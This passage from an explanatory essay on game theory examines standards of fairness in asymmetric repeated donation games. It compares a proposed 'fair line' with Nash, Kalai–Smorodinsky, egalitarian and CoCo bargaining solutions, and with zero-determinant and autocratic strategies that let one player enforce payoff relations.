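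Without payments, X can get a larger return only by helping less. To make the players' payoffs proportional to the benefits they give, X has to cooperate about 72% as often as Y, slightly less than the 75% that equality requires. If Y always cooperates, X gives about 2.17 per round and gets 1.28, while Y gives 2 and gets 1.17. This is an odd way to reward the better helper, since Y loses much more than X gains when X helps less.

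A defender of the line can reply that both players do the same amount. On the line they cooperate equally often, and in the running example each act of help lowers the giver's payoff by 1. X's help may be worth more only because X happens to have a talent, and many people think effort deserves a reward but talent doesn't. Or X's help may be worth more because Y is in greater need. If X drives Y to hospital and Y drives X to the cinema, X has given more, but it would be strange to conclude that Y should get less out of the arrangement.

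This is a good reply to the objection that X does more than a fair share of the work, but a weaker justification for the payoffs. If effort is what counts and both make the same effort, equity theory implies that they should get 1.5 each, not 1 and 2.

The line also does not guarantee equal costs. They are equal in this example, but in the earlier case where both players gave a benefit of 4, the cost of helping was 1 for X and 2 for Y. Mutual cooperation therefore gave X a payoff of 3 and Y a payoff of 2. On the fair line, Y bears twice the cost and gets the smaller payoff.

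A better reply for the defender is that the objection requires a common unit. The benefit that X gives is a change in Y's payoff, so we measure it on Y's scale. If we halve Y's payoffs, X's contribution falls from 3 to 1.5 while Y's stays at 2, and Y now looks like the greater contributor. Nobody can say which of them contributes more without a common unit. But if there is one, the contribution objection is serious, and the main argument for preferring the line to equality no longer applies.

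### When mutual cooperation is a poor end point

The line is a sensible standard only if both players gain from mutual cooperation, which Dimou and McAvoy's conditions (b_X > c_X and b_Y > c_Y) don't ensure. For example, if b_X = 5, c_X = 3, b_Y = 2 and c_Y = 1, mutual cooperation gives X a payoff of −1 and Y a payoff of 4. The line from (0, 0) to (−1, 4) slopes downwards, so X loses 1 for every 4 that Y gains. The payoffs are still on the line exactly when both players cooperate equally often, but X does best on it by never cooperating.

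Yet these players could both benefit from helping each other. If Y always cooperates and X cooperates in three eighths of the rounds, they get equal payoffs of 0.875, which is better for both than mutual defection. The fair line excludes this outcome because X benefits from the exchange only if X helps less often than Y.

The extra conditions for a true dilemma, b_Y > c_X and b_X > c_Y, rule out such cases. At most one of these conditions can fail, because under Dimou and McAvoy's conditions the two payoffs from mutual cooperation always add up to more than 0. If b_Y equals c_X, the line is vertical, and X gets nothing however much the two cooperate. If b_Y is slightly larger, both players gain, but possibly very unequally. With b_Y = 1.01 and the other values from the running example, mutual cooperation gives X 0.01 and Y 2. The extra conditions ensure that both players gain from mutual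 cooperation, but someone could still reasonably reject the split as unfair.

Outside the donation game, mutual cooperation may not be efficient. Suppose that mutual cooperation still pays X 1 and Y 2, but a lone defector, whether X or Y, gets 5 while the other player gets −1. By taking turns at defecting, each player averages (5 − 1)/2 = 2, so X does better than under mutual cooperation and Y does equally well. The players can also reach a point on the fair line beyond mutual cooperation, about (1.33, 2.67), if X is the lone defector in 7 rounds out of 18 and Y in the other 11. But the slope of the line still comes from mutual cooperation, an outcome the players have no reason to choose.

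Some games have several cooperative outcomes. Dimou and McAvoy analyse a symmetric donation game with two levels of help, in which a player can give 3 at a cost of 1, or 4 at a cost of 2.5. If both choose the lower level, each gets 2, and if both choose the higher level, each gets 1.5. Both outcomes are on the line of equal payoffs, so the line is the same whichever one counts as mutual cooperation.

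The choice of what counts as mutual cooperation can make a large difference when the players are unequal. Suppose that in the running example Y can also give 3 at a cost of 2, while X has the same choices as before. If both help and Y gives the smaller amount, X gets 1 and Y gets 2. If Y gives the larger amount, X gets 2 and Y gets 1. Both outcomes are efficient and have the same total, but the line from mutual defection favors Y by two to one in the first case and X by the same ratio in the second. Y would therefore like the smaller gift to count as cooperation, and X would like the larger one. Before they can draw the line, the players have to agree on what each owes the other, which is most of what they disagree about.

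In other games, no single action counts as cooperating. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of Braithwaite's case, Luke gets 0 and Matthew gets 1/9 if both neighbours play their instruments, while Luke gets 1/6 and Matthew gets 0 if neither does. If we treat staying silent as cooperation, the line runs downwards from (0, 1/9) to (1/6, 0), so Matthew does worse under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection. Both do better than in either of these outcomes if exactly one of them plays. Luke gets 1 and Matthew gets 2/9 if only Luke plays, and Luke gets 1/2 and Matthew gets 1 if only Matthew does.

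If the neighbours take turns and each plays on half the evenings, Luke averages 0.75 and Matthew about 0.61. Drawing a line from the outcome where both play to these averages would assume that they should have the same number of evenings, which Braithwaite's calculation was supposed to determine.

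## How do bargaining theory's rules divide the same gains?

Bargaining theorists try to answer questions like Braithwaite's without first deciding which outcome counts as mutual cooperation. They describe a situation by its feasible set, which contains every pair of payoffs the players could agree on, and its disagreement point, the pair they get if they don't agree. Together these make up a bargaining problem. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one feasible pair in every such problem. Theorists assume that the players will keep their agreement.

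The feasible set for X and Y is the parallelogram of payoff pairs in the running example. Mutual defection is the natural disagreement point here, whether or not it is a good moral baseline, so both players start from 0. We assume for now that they can't pay each other.

The parallelogram has two efficient edges. X always cooperates on one, where π_Y = 2.5 − π_X/2, and Y always cooperates on the other, where π_Y = 5 − 3π_X.

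### Nash's rule

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. He concluded that they should choose the outcome with the largest product of gains,

(π_X − d_X)·(π_Y − d_Y),

where (d_X, d_Y) is the disagreement point.

In the running example, the payoffs from mutual cooperation have a product of 1 × 2 = 2. If X then defects in one round out of 100, X's payoff rises by 0.01, or 1%, and Y's falls by 0.03, or 1.5%, so the product falls. It also falls if Y defects in one round out of 100, because Y gains 0.5% and X loses 2%. With each further defection, the percentage loss exceeds the percentage gain by more. Nash's rule therefore picks (1, 2), the end point of the fair line. The best equal outcome, 1.25 each, has a product of about 1.56.

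Nash derived the rule from four conditions. The outcome must be efficient, and it must not depend on the units of either player's payoffs. If the feasible set is symmetric, the players must gain equally. The last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, says that players who would choose an outcome from a large set should also choose it from any smaller set that contains it. Nash defended this condition by arguing that two people who would settle on a bargain anyway should be willing to agree not to pursue some of the other possible bargains.

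In the running example, his proof starts by halving Y's payoffs, so that mutual cooperation pays each player 1. No feasible pair then totals more than 2, so the feasible set fits inside a large square that is symmetric around the line of equal payoffs and has one side along the line where payoffs total 2. If every pair in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would require (1, 1). The real feasible set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by independence the players should choose it there too. Doubling Y's payoffs to restore the original scale turns this solution into (1, 2).

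Nash's rule gives both people equal gains in a symmetric problem, but not necessarily in other problems. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. With the utilities Nash assigns to these goods, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. But Nash treats each person's units of utility as arbitrary, so the difference doesn't mean that Bill gains more.

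Nash's rule and the fair line lead to the same outcome in the running example only because the product happens to peak at a corner of the feasible set, so their agreement doesn't support the fair line. If Y becomes worse at helping, and b_Y falls from 2 to 1.2, mutual cooperation pays X 0.2 and Y 2. If X then defects in one round out of 100, X gains 5% and Y still loses only 1.5%, so the product rises.

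To find the new peak, we let Y always cooperate, so that π_X = 1.2 − x and π_Y = 3x − 1. Eliminating x gives π_Y = 2.6 − 3π_X. The product is then π_X·(2.6 − 3π_X), which is zero at π_X = 0 and π_X = 2.6/3 and peaks halfway between, at π_X = 2.6/6 ≈ 0.43. Y then gets 1.30, and X cooperates in about 77% of rounds. For equal payoffs, 2.6 − 3π_X = π_X, so each gets 0.65 and X cooperates in 55% of rounds. Nash's rule therefore gives a compromise between the fair line's (0.2, 2) and equal payoffs.

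The change comes at b_Y = 5/3, where a small cut in X's cooperation raises X's payoff by the same percentage as it lowers Y's. Below that value, X has so little to gain from mutual cooperation that Nash's rule lets X cooperate less. This is because a party with little to gain from an agreement generally has a stronger bargaining position, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) explain in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. That may describe how people bargain well, but it is a questionable principle of fairness. Nash said that the symmetry condition expresses equal bargaining skill.

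### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

Economists have long criticised the independence condition. Suppose a new regulation forbids any agreement that pays Y more than 2. Nash's rule still picks (1, 2), because that outcome remains available. But Y could previously hope for as much as 2.5, so one might expect Y to settle for less now. More generally, *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) explains that the condition requires the same choice even when the loss of options greatly changes the balance of bargaining power.

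In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced independence with individual monotonicity. Roughly, if new options let one player get more at every payoff the other might receive, and the other's best possible payoff stays the same, the first player should not end up worse off.

Nash's rule violates this condition. Suppose two players each get 0 without an agreement, and can agree on (0, 10), (7, 7), (10, 0) or any lottery between them. Nash's rule picks (7, 7). Now add the option (10, 6). Whatever the first player gets, the second can now have at least as much as before, and usually more. But the product of their payoffs is largest at (10, 6), so the second player drops from 7 to 6.

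The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each player the same fraction of their largest possible gain. A player's ideal payoff is the highest they can get while leaving the other no worse off than without an agreement. The two ideal payoffs form the ideal point, which the players usually can't reach. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* describes the solution as the highest feasible point on the line from the disagreement point to the ideal point. In the game with the extra option, both players get about 7.14.

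In the running example, X does best if Y always cooperates and X cooperates just enough to leave Y with 0. Then 3x − 1 = 0, so x = 1/3 and X gets 2 − 1/3 = 5/3. Y does best if X always cooperates and Y cooperates just enough to leave X with 0. Then 2y − 1 = 0, so y = 1/2 and Y gets 3 − 1/2 = 5/2. The line from (0, 0) to (5/3, 5/2) has slope 1.5. It meets the efficient edge where 5 − 3π_X = 1.5π_X, which gives π_X = 10/9 ≈ 1.11 and π_Y = 5/3 ≈ 1.67. Each player gets two thirds of their ideal payoff. Y always cooperates, and X cooperates in eight rounds out of nine.

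The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and the fair line are both based on a line from mutual defection and differ only in where it ends. In a donation game where both players gain from mutual cooperation, the ideal payoffs are always in the ratio b_Y to b_X. The rule therefore divides the gains in proportion to the benefit each player receives from one act of help, here 2 to 3. The fair line subtracts each player's own cost first, which gives 1 to 2.

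The players can find the ideal point without agreeing on what counts as mutual cooperation, which avoids one difficulty with the fair line. But they must give weight to outcomes that neither could reasonably expect the other to accept. For example, Y's claim to a larger share rests on an agreement that would leave X with nothing.

### Equal and proportional gains

More options can still hurt a player under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. While the regulation caps Y's payoff at 2, the ideal point is (5/3, 2), and the rule gives X about 1.19 and Y about 1.43. When the regulation ends, X's payoff falls to 1.11, even though the players have lost no options.

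This can't happen under the egalitarian rule, which makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible. Kalai (1977) studied this rule as part of a larger family in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. In the running example, it gives each player 1.25, the best equal outcome, with or without the cap. If b_Y rises from 1.2 to 2, both players' payoffs rise from 0.65 to 1.25.

The other rules in the family are proportional. Each divides the players' gains in a fixed ratio, which need not be 1:1 but is the same in every game. A ratio of 1:2 would give (1, 2) in the running example, just like the fair line. But the fair line's ratio depends on the payoffs from mutual cooperation, and it changes from 1:2 to 1:10 when b_Y falls to 1.2.

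Dividing gains equally, or in any other fixed ratio, requires measuring the players' payoffs in a common unit. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules don't require one, because changing one player's unit multiplies every Nash product by the same number and leaves each player's fraction of their ideal payoff unchanged.

### Payments and threats

If the players can pay each other in a unit they value equally, these rules all give the same payoffs. Every efficient outcome of the running example then totals 3. The product of two numbers with a fixed total is largest when they are equal, so Nash's rule gives each player 1.5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does too, because each player's ideal payoff is 3, and so does the egalitarian rule. Nash noted that bargainers who can use money this way should make the same money profit. When X and Y can't make payments, his rule leads instead to the end point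 of the fair line.

The players may still disagree about which payoffs to measure their gains from. If mutual defection gave Y a payoff of 1 instead of 0, an equal split of the remaining gain of 2 would give X 1 in total and Y 2. So each player wants a disagreement point that is good for them and bad for the other.

Nash's 1950 theory avoided this problem by assuming that neither player could affect the other's well-being without consent. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash dropped the assumption and added threats. Each player first chooses what to do if negotiations fail, and the payoffs from these two threats become the disagreement point. The players then divide the gains by Nash's earlier rule. They choose their threats with that division in mind, so a player may threaten an action that would hurt both if it would hurt the other more.

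When the players can pay each other, the result has a simple formula, which Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, call the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. They split the original game into two games. In the team game, both players receive the average of their original payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive game, X receives X's original payoff minus Y's, divided by two, and Y receives the same amount with the opposite sign. Each player's payoffs in the two games add up to the original payoff.

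| Moves (X, Y) | Original payoffs | Each player's payoff in the team game | X's payoff in the competitive game |
|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | 1, 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| (C, D) | −1, 3 | 1 | −2 |
| (D, C) | 2, −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (D, D) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best outcome of the team game is mutual cooperation, which gives each player 1.5. In the competitive game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0. Each player's CoCo value is the sum of these results, 1.5 + 0 = 1.5. To reach it, both players cooperate and Y pays X 0.5.

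In the Sacrifice game, one of Kalai and Kalai's examples, one player can either do nothing or give up $1 so that the other gains $3. The CoCo value is $1 each, so the player who makes the sacrifice receives $2 from the other. X's half of the running example is the same game. In Y's half, Y gives up 1 and X gains 2, so the CoCo value is 0.5 each and X pays Y 1.5. X therefore receives 2 and pays 1.5, which leaves the net payment of 0.5 to X.

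The CoCo value is the same for both players in any asymmetric donation game, because defecting is each player's strongest threat and mutual defection gives both players 0. In other games it can be unequal. For the two hot-dog vendors, the team game is worth $340 each and the competitive game is worth $100 to the first vendor, so the first vendor gets $440 and the second gets $240. The second vendor receives $160 for moving to the airport, but equal earnings would require $260.

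### Should the power to harm pay?

Suppose X can now sabotage Y's work instead of helping, which lowers X's payoff by 0.2 and Y's by 1. X would threaten to sabotage and Y would threaten to defect if negotiations fail, which would give them −0.2 and −1. Half the difference is 0.4, so the CoCo values become 1.9 for X and 1.1 for Y. Y now pays X 0.9 instead of 0.5, although X never carries out the sabotage and is no more helpful than before.

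In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the blogger Diffractor objects that the CoCo value rewards people for inventing ways to hurt each other. If a player can costlessly do something that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the CoCo value gives that player an extra $500.

Kalai and Kalai derive the value partly from the condition that an extra option should never lower a player's payoff, and Diffractor traces the problem to this condition. Kalai and Kalai defend it as a natural principle for an arbitrator, who should not punish players for revealing more options. Diffractor replies with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel can't swerve, so a sensible opponent will. If that driver gets a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that they take turns swerving.

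Diffractor tentatively suggests instead counting gains from a fallback that neither player would want to leave if negotiations failed. Sabotage isn't credible by this standard, because X would get 0.2 more by defecting. The credible fallback is mutual defection, and splitting the gains from it equally gives each player 1.5 again. More generally, Diffractor suggests using a correlated equilibrium, in which the players follow a shared random signal, such as a traffic light, and neither gains by ignoring it.

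Many games have several such equilibria, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose among them or to extend the rule to more than two players. One commenter on the post suggests using whatever actually happens when bargaining fails, but points out that nobody observes this if the players always agree.

A credible fallback can still include harm. In the earlier case, Y gains by taking tools worth 0.5 from X's shed, so Y would carry out the theft. The fallback is then (−0.5, 0.5), and splitting the gain of 3 equally from there gives X 1 and Y 2. Diffractor's proposal therefore still rewards profitable theft, although it removes the reward for threats that a player would rather not carry out.

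*Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) develops the approach with threats further. It gives a simple formula for games with any number of players, and for two players the formula matches Kalai and Kalai's solution.

Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues note in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* that the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all lead to mutual cooperation in the ordinary symmetric prisoner's dilemma. In the asymmetric donation game, the rules lead to different outcomes, so two negotiators who each follow a reasonable rule can still disagree. The table compares the rules with the best outcome on the fair line, using mutual defection as the disagreement point. Only the CoCo value involves payments.

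| Rule | Payoffs (X, Y) | Total | Payoffs if b_Y = 1.2 | Does rescaling one player's payoffs change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair line | 1, 2 | 3 | 0.2, 2 | No |
| Nash | 1, 2 | 3 | 0.43, 1.30 | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1.11, 1.67 | 2.78 | 0.47, 1.18 | No |
| Egalitarian | 1.25, 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.65, 0.65 | Yes |
| CoCo | 1.5, 1.5 | 3 | 1.1, 1.1 | Yes |

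## Can one player enforce equal or fair payoffs alone?

The bargaining rules assume that the players reach a binding agreement. Without one, a player in a repeated game may still be able to choose a strategy that fixes how the two payoffs are related, whatever the other player does. In the running example, X can enforce equal payoffs this way if the game lasts at least four rounds on average, but Y can't, however long it lasts. Neither player can keep the payoffs exactly on the fair line in a game that eventually ends, but tit-for-tat comes close if the game is long.

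### Lines that one player can enforce

X can easily enforce some relations between the payoffs. For example, if X cooperates in every round, the payoffs are π_X = 2y − 1 and π_Y = 3 − y, so π_X + 2π_Y = 5 whatever Y does. This line slopes downwards, and Y can gain at X's expense by defecting. X would prefer a line that slopes upwards, because then Y can gain only if X gains too.

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that upward-sloping lines are also available. A player in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma can choose numbers α, β and γ, within limits, and make

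α·π_X + β·π_Y + γ = 0

hold against every opponent. They called such strategies zero-determinant, after a quantity in their proof (a determinant) that the strategy sets to zero. Ueda (2025), in *Properties of zero-determinant strategies in multichannel games*, recalls that researchers had commonly believed such control to be impossible.

Dimou and McAvoy study a broader class, autocratic strategies, which can also enforce nonlinear relations between payoffs. An autocratic strategy works even against an opponent who remembers every earlier round. But it enforces the relation only on average over all the ways the game could go, so a single game can still end unevenly.

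In a symmetric game, the best-known lines have the form κ − π_X = χ·(κ − π_Y), with χ of at least 1. If χ is 1, the line is the same as the reference line π_X = π_Y. If χ is above 1, the two lines cross only at (κ, κ), and the type of strategy depends on κ. If κ is the payoff from mutual defection, the strategy is extortionate, and X gains χ times as much as Y relative to that payoff. If κ is the payoff from mutual cooperation, the strategy is generous, and X falls short of that payoff by χ times as much as Y does.

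Unequal players need separate baselines, so McAvoy and Hauert (2016), in *Autocratic strategies for alternating games*, use π_X − κ_X = χ·(π_Y − κ_Y), where κ_X and κ_Y are the baselines. Dimou and McAvoy do the same in the asymmetric donation game, with the fair line as the reference. In the running example, the line of equal payoffs crosses the fair line at mutual defection and gives X more than the fair line does whenever Y's payoff is positive. An X who insists on equal payoffs is therefore extortionate relative to the fair line, although few people would describe an even split that way.

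### Correcting the gap in the next round

The table shows how far each outcome of a single round misses the two standards.

| Moves (X, Y) | π_Y − π_X (zero under equality) | π_Y − 2π_X (zero under fairness) |
|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | 1 | 0 |
| (C, D) | 4 | 5 |
| (D, C) | −3 | −5 |
| (D, D) | 0 | 0 |

Ueda (2023), in *On the implementation of zero-determinant strategies in repeated games*, shows that X can enforce a payoff relation in an infinitely repeated game exactly when X has two suitable actions. Whatever Y does, one must keep the signed gap between the round's payoffs and the relation at or above zero, and the other must keep it at or below zero. X can enforce equality because cooperating puts Y ahead by 1 or 4, while defecting leaves Y level or behind by 3.

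X still has to move without knowing what Y will do in the same round, so X makes up for Y's move in the round after it. When Y cooperates, the payoff gap shifts by 3 in X's favour. X can shift it back by 4 by cooperating in the next round, which counts λ times as much. If X cooperates in that round with probability p, the two shifts cancel on average when 4λp = 3, so p = 0.75/λ. When Y defects, X has nothing to make up for and defects in the next round. X also defects in the first round, since Y hasn't moved yet.

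Dimou and McAvoy call the general version of this idea next-round correction. Let φ_t be the miss in round t, and give each of X's actions a number ψ. The simplest form of the condition is that in every round

φ_t = ψ_t − λ·ψ_(t+1) − (1 − λ)·ψ_0,

where ψ_t belongs to X's action in round t, ψ_(t+1) to the next action and ψ_0 to the first. If X decides by chance, the last two are expected values. To see why this works, multiply the equation for round t by λ^t and add up all the rounds. What each round subtracts for X's next action, the next round adds back, so only ψ_0 survives from the first two terms. The last terms add up to −ψ_0, and the total miss is zero. For equality, ψ is 4 for cooperating and 0 for defecting.

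We can check the result with cooperation rates. X never cooperates in the first round, and in each later round X cooperates with probability 0.75/λ times y_(t−1), where y_(t−1) is 1 if Y cooperated in the previous round and 0 if not. Therefore

x = (1 − λ)·(0.75/λ)·(λ·y_0 + λ²·y_1 + …) = 0.75·(1 − λ)·(y_0 + λ·y_1 + …) = 0.75y.

This is the condition for equal payoffs in the running example. It makes π_X = 2y − 0.75y = 1.25y and π_Y = 2.25y − y = 1.25y.

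Y therefore does best by cooperating in every round, which gives each player 1.25. But X can't force Y to cooperate. If Y always defects, both get 0, and a player who resents the terms may prefer that.

Y also risks a loss if the game ends early. If λ is 0.9 and Y cooperates from the start, the game has a one in ten chance of ending after the first round, with X on 2 and Y on −1. Longer games make up for this loss on average, but a Y who plays only once may not recover it.

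### How long the game must last

A probability can't be larger than 1, so X's strategy requires 0.75/λ ≤ 1, or λ ≥ 0.75. The game must therefore last at least four rounds on average.

No strategy lets X enforce equal payoffs in a shorter game, where λ is below 0.75. If Y never cooperates, equal payoffs require X never to cooperate either, so X has to defect in the first round. If Y always cooperates, equal payoffs require X to reach a cooperation rate of 0.75. But the first round has a weight of 1 − λ, so after defecting in it, X can reach a rate of at most λ.

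Dimou and McAvoy give a formula for the minimum discount factor, λ_min, that works for any relation and any finite set of actions. Take the action that pushes the miss up, and let M⁺ and m⁺ be the largest and smallest misses that Y's choices can produce when X uses it. Let M⁻ and m⁻ be the same for the action that pushes the miss down. For this pair of actions,

λ_min = 1 − (m⁺ − M⁻)/max(M⁺ − M⁻, m⁺ − m⁻).

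The numerator is the gap between the highest miss under one of X's actions and the lowest miss under the other. The larger this gap, the shorter the game can be. For equality, cooperating gives misses between 1 and 4 and defecting gives misses between −3 and 0, so λ_min = 1 − (1 − 0)/max(4, 4) = 0.75.

If X can choose among several pairs of actions, λ only has to reach the lowest λ_min among them. The actions in a pair may themselves be random. In one of Dimou and McAvoy's examples, X needs a λ of at least 3/4 when switching between two non-random actions, but only 2/3 when switching between one of them and a coin toss over both.

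In donation games the formula becomes simpler, because each player's move shifts the miss by a fixed amount. λ_min is then the shift that Y's move can cause divided by the shift that X's move can cause. For equality it is

λ_min = (b_Y + c_Y)/(b_X + c_X),

or 3/4 in the running example. If b_X rises to 30, it falls to 3/31, and X can enforce equality even in a game that usually ends after one round.

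For Y the fraction is inverted to 4/3, and no discount factor is that high. If X cooperates in every round, X gets at most 1 and Y gets at least 2, so Y cannot make the payoffs equal. In general, only the player who gains less from mutual cooperation can enforce equality in a donation game that eventually ends. If both gain the same, λ_min is 1, so either player can enforce equality only if the game never ends. Dimou and McAvoy prove a similar result for symmetric games in general. If a player cannot equalise the payoffs by behaving the same way in every round, without reacting to the other player, then they can enforce equality only if the game never ends. In the symmetric prisoner's dilemma, for example, tit-for-tat equalises the payoffs only in the endless game. X can enforce equality in a finite game because X gains less than Y from mutual cooperation.

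X can also demand more than an equal payoff. Suppose X wants to gain χ for every 1 that Y gains, so that π_X = χ·π_Y. Substituting the cooperation rates gives x = y·(2 + χ)/(1 + 3χ). The fraction (2 + χ)/(1 + 3χ) is also λ_min when χ is at least 1/2. The table gives some examples.

| X's gain for every 1 that Y gains | λ_min | Average rounds needed | Payoffs (X, Y) if Y always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
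| 0.5 (the fair line) | 1 | Endless | 1, 2 |
| 1 (equality) | 0.75 | 4 | 1.25, 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 2.3 | 1.43, 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 1.8 | 1.56, 0.31 |

The more X demands, the shorter the game can be, because X then needs to cooperate less with Y and can more easily start with a defection. In all four cases, Y still does best by always cooperating.

Y can also enforce a gain of 5 for every 1 that X gains, which requires a λ of at least 8/11, or about 0.73. So each player can enforce payoff lines that pass through the mutual-defection point and favor that player more than the fair line does, but only X's lines include the equal-payoff line.

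Dimou and McAvoy map λ_min for this game. Their heat map classifies each line by the point and angle at which it crosses the fair line. The line of equal payoffs is about 18 degrees from the fair line, in the region that X can enforce in finite games. As the angle approaches zero, λ_min rises to 1.

### How close tit-for-tat comes to the fair line

Fairness requires both players to cooperate at the same rate, but X cannot guarantee this because of the first round. To match Y's rate, X must cooperate from the first round if Y always cooperates and defect from the first round if Y always defects. X has to make the first move without knowing which kind of opponent Y is, so no strategy can keep the payoffs exactly on the fair line against both.

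The formula for λ_min gives the same answer. X can push the miss up by cooperating, which gives 0 or 5, or down by defecting, which gives −5 or 0. But the lowest miss from cooperating equals the highest from defecting, so the gap between them is 0 and λ_min = 1 − 0/5 = 1. Dimou and McAvoy conclude that fairness is "practically infeasible" in games with a finite horizon.

This is too pessimistic if X is content to get close. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies Y, so x = (1 − λ) + λy. Putting this into the earlier equation 2π_X − π_Y = 5(y − x) gives

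2π_X − π_Y = −5·(1 − λ)·(1 − y).

X therefore falls short of the fair line by 5(1 − λ)(1 − y). The shortfall is largest when Y never cooperates, at 0.5 for games that average ten rounds and 0.05 for games that average a hundred. It shrinks as games get longer because tit-for-tat never puts X more than one act of cooperation ahead of Y, and one act hardly affects the average over a long game.

X can halve the worst miss, to at most 2.5(1 − λ) in either direction, by tossing a coin for the first move and copying Y from then on. No strategy can guarantee less, because X's first move will be wrong at least half the time against an opponent who always cooperates or against one who always defects.

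The deviation from fair payoffs also depends on Y, and it disappears if Y always cooperates. Against tit-for-tat, a Y who wants the highest payoff will always cooperate when λ is above 1/3, and the payoffs are then exactly 1 and 2. So if Y is self-interested and knows how X plays, X can achieve the fair outcome in a game that lasts only one and a half rounds on average, whereas enforcing equality requires an average of four rounds. Dimou and McAvoy's phrase is right only about exact fairness against every possible opponent, including those who lower their own payoffs by defecting.

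In short games against such opponents, however, tit-for-tat can miss the fair line by as much as 1.25 when λ is 0.75, even though X can enforce equality exactly at that λ. Tit-for-tat then gives x = 0.25 + 0.75y, so Y always finishes exactly 1 ahead of X. The line π_Y = π_X + 1 crosses the fair line at mutual cooperation, which makes tit-for-tat a generous strategy. It is generous at every λ between 1/3 and 1, but its line turns towards the fair line as the game gets longer.

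If X cares only about not getting less than the fair line gives, X can defect first and copy Y afterwards. Then x = λy and 2π_X − π_Y = 5(1 − λ)y, which is never negative. Dimou and McAvoy show more generally that some autocratic strategies keep the payoffs on one side of a line instead of on it.

Y can also use tit-for-tat, which misses the fair line by 5(1 − λ)(1 − x), this time in X's favour. In a long game, either player can therefore keep the payoffs close to the fair line, but only X can keep them equal.

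### Memory and mistakes

Dimou and McAvoy prove that a longer memory does not let a player enforce more relations. If any strategy can enforce a relation, a "two-point reactive learning strategy" can enforce it too. A player using this strategy chooses between two fixed actions, either of which may itself be random. The probability of choosing each action depends only on the opponent's last move and the probabilities the player used in the previous round.

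In donation games, even those earlier probabilities are unnecessary. X's equality strategy, for instance, uses only Y's last move. A computer can also quickly work out whether a relation is enforceable, what λ_min is, and which strategy to use.

Enforcement is harder when payoffs aren't simply sums of costs and benefits. Dimou and McAvoy mixed tit-for-tat with constant defection in various proportions and played each mixture against 10,000 random opponents. The payoffs for each mixture fell on a line in a donation game, but they generally covered an area in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Player X would need a more elaborate strategy to keep them on a line in that game.

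These results assume that X always sees Y's moves correctly. If Y always cooperates and X misreads 5% of Y's moves while playing the equality strategy, X's cooperation rate falls from 0.75 to about 0.71, and the payoffs become 1.29 for X and 1.14 for Y.

X can't fully repair this. If X can mistake a defection for cooperation, X will sometimes cooperate with a Y who never does, which puts Y ahead. X could prevent this only by never cooperating, but then the payoffs would be unequal whenever Y cooperated. So with even a small chance of such mistakes, exact equality is as unattainable in a finite game as exact fairness, and X can only get close to either. This weakens Dimou and McAvoy's contrast between the two standards, at least for real players.

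The results also assume that only one player tries to enforce a payoff relation. Dimou and McAvoy leave open which relations can hold when both players try at once.

### Enforcement in other games

Ueda (2023) extends the idea to asymmetric potential games. In a potential game, a single function gives the change in any player's payoff when that player switches actions and the other player's action stays the same. Every asymmetric donation game is a potential game, because a player who switches from cooperating to defecting always gains exactly the cost of cooperating.

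Ueda proves that, apart from a trivial case, at least one player in a two-player potential game can enforce a line along which both players gain equally. In an asymmetric prisoner's dilemma the line is

π_X − (T_X + S_X)/2 = π_Y − (T_Y + S_Y)/2.

The player who gains less from mutual cooperation can enforce this relation, just as that player can enforce equal payoffs in the donation game. In the running example, that player is again X. The enforced line is π_X − 0.5 = π_Y − 1, so Y's payoff is always 0.5 higher than X's. This line crosses the fair line halfway between mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

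To keep the payoffs on the line, X cooperates with probability 6/7 after mutual cooperation and 1/7 after mutual defection. X always cooperates after defecting alone and never after cooperating alone. If Y always cooperates, X gets 1.125 and Y gets 1.625. Ueda suggests viewing this relation as an extension of fairness from symmetric games, but in the running example it is neither equal nor fair by Dimou and McAvoy's standards. The result assumes an infinitely repeated game without discounting.

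In the donation game, X can enforce equality because X's moves affect the payoff gap more than Y's do. A player can also have more influence by moving more often. McAvoy and Hauert study games in which chance decides who moves in each round. When both players have the same costs and benefits and X makes a share ω of the moves, the condition for enforcing equal payoffs is λω ≥ 1/2. If X makes two thirds of the moves, for example, λ must be at least 3/4.

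McAvoy and Hauert apply this to grooming among primates. Subordinate animals often groom dominant ones more than they are groomed in return, so the subordinate has more relations to choose from. In both cases, the player who gives more and gets less back has more ways to control the payoffs.

People often play several games with each other at once, and these games can affect each other. Ueda (2025) proves that if a player can equalise the total payoffs from several symmetric games played side by side, the player can also equalise the payoffs in each game separately. Linking symmetric games therefore doesn't give a player any new power to enforce equality.

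In asymmetric games, a player who can't enforce equal payoffs in one game may be able to do so across two. Y can't enforce equality in the running example. Suppose X and Y also play a second game with their roles reversed, so that X gives 2 and Y gives 3, each at a cost of 1. Across both games, each player's moves can shift the gap between their total payoffs by 3 + 4 = 7, so Y can equalise the totals if the games never end. Similarly, two colleagues who are unequal in one kind of help could restore the balance through another.

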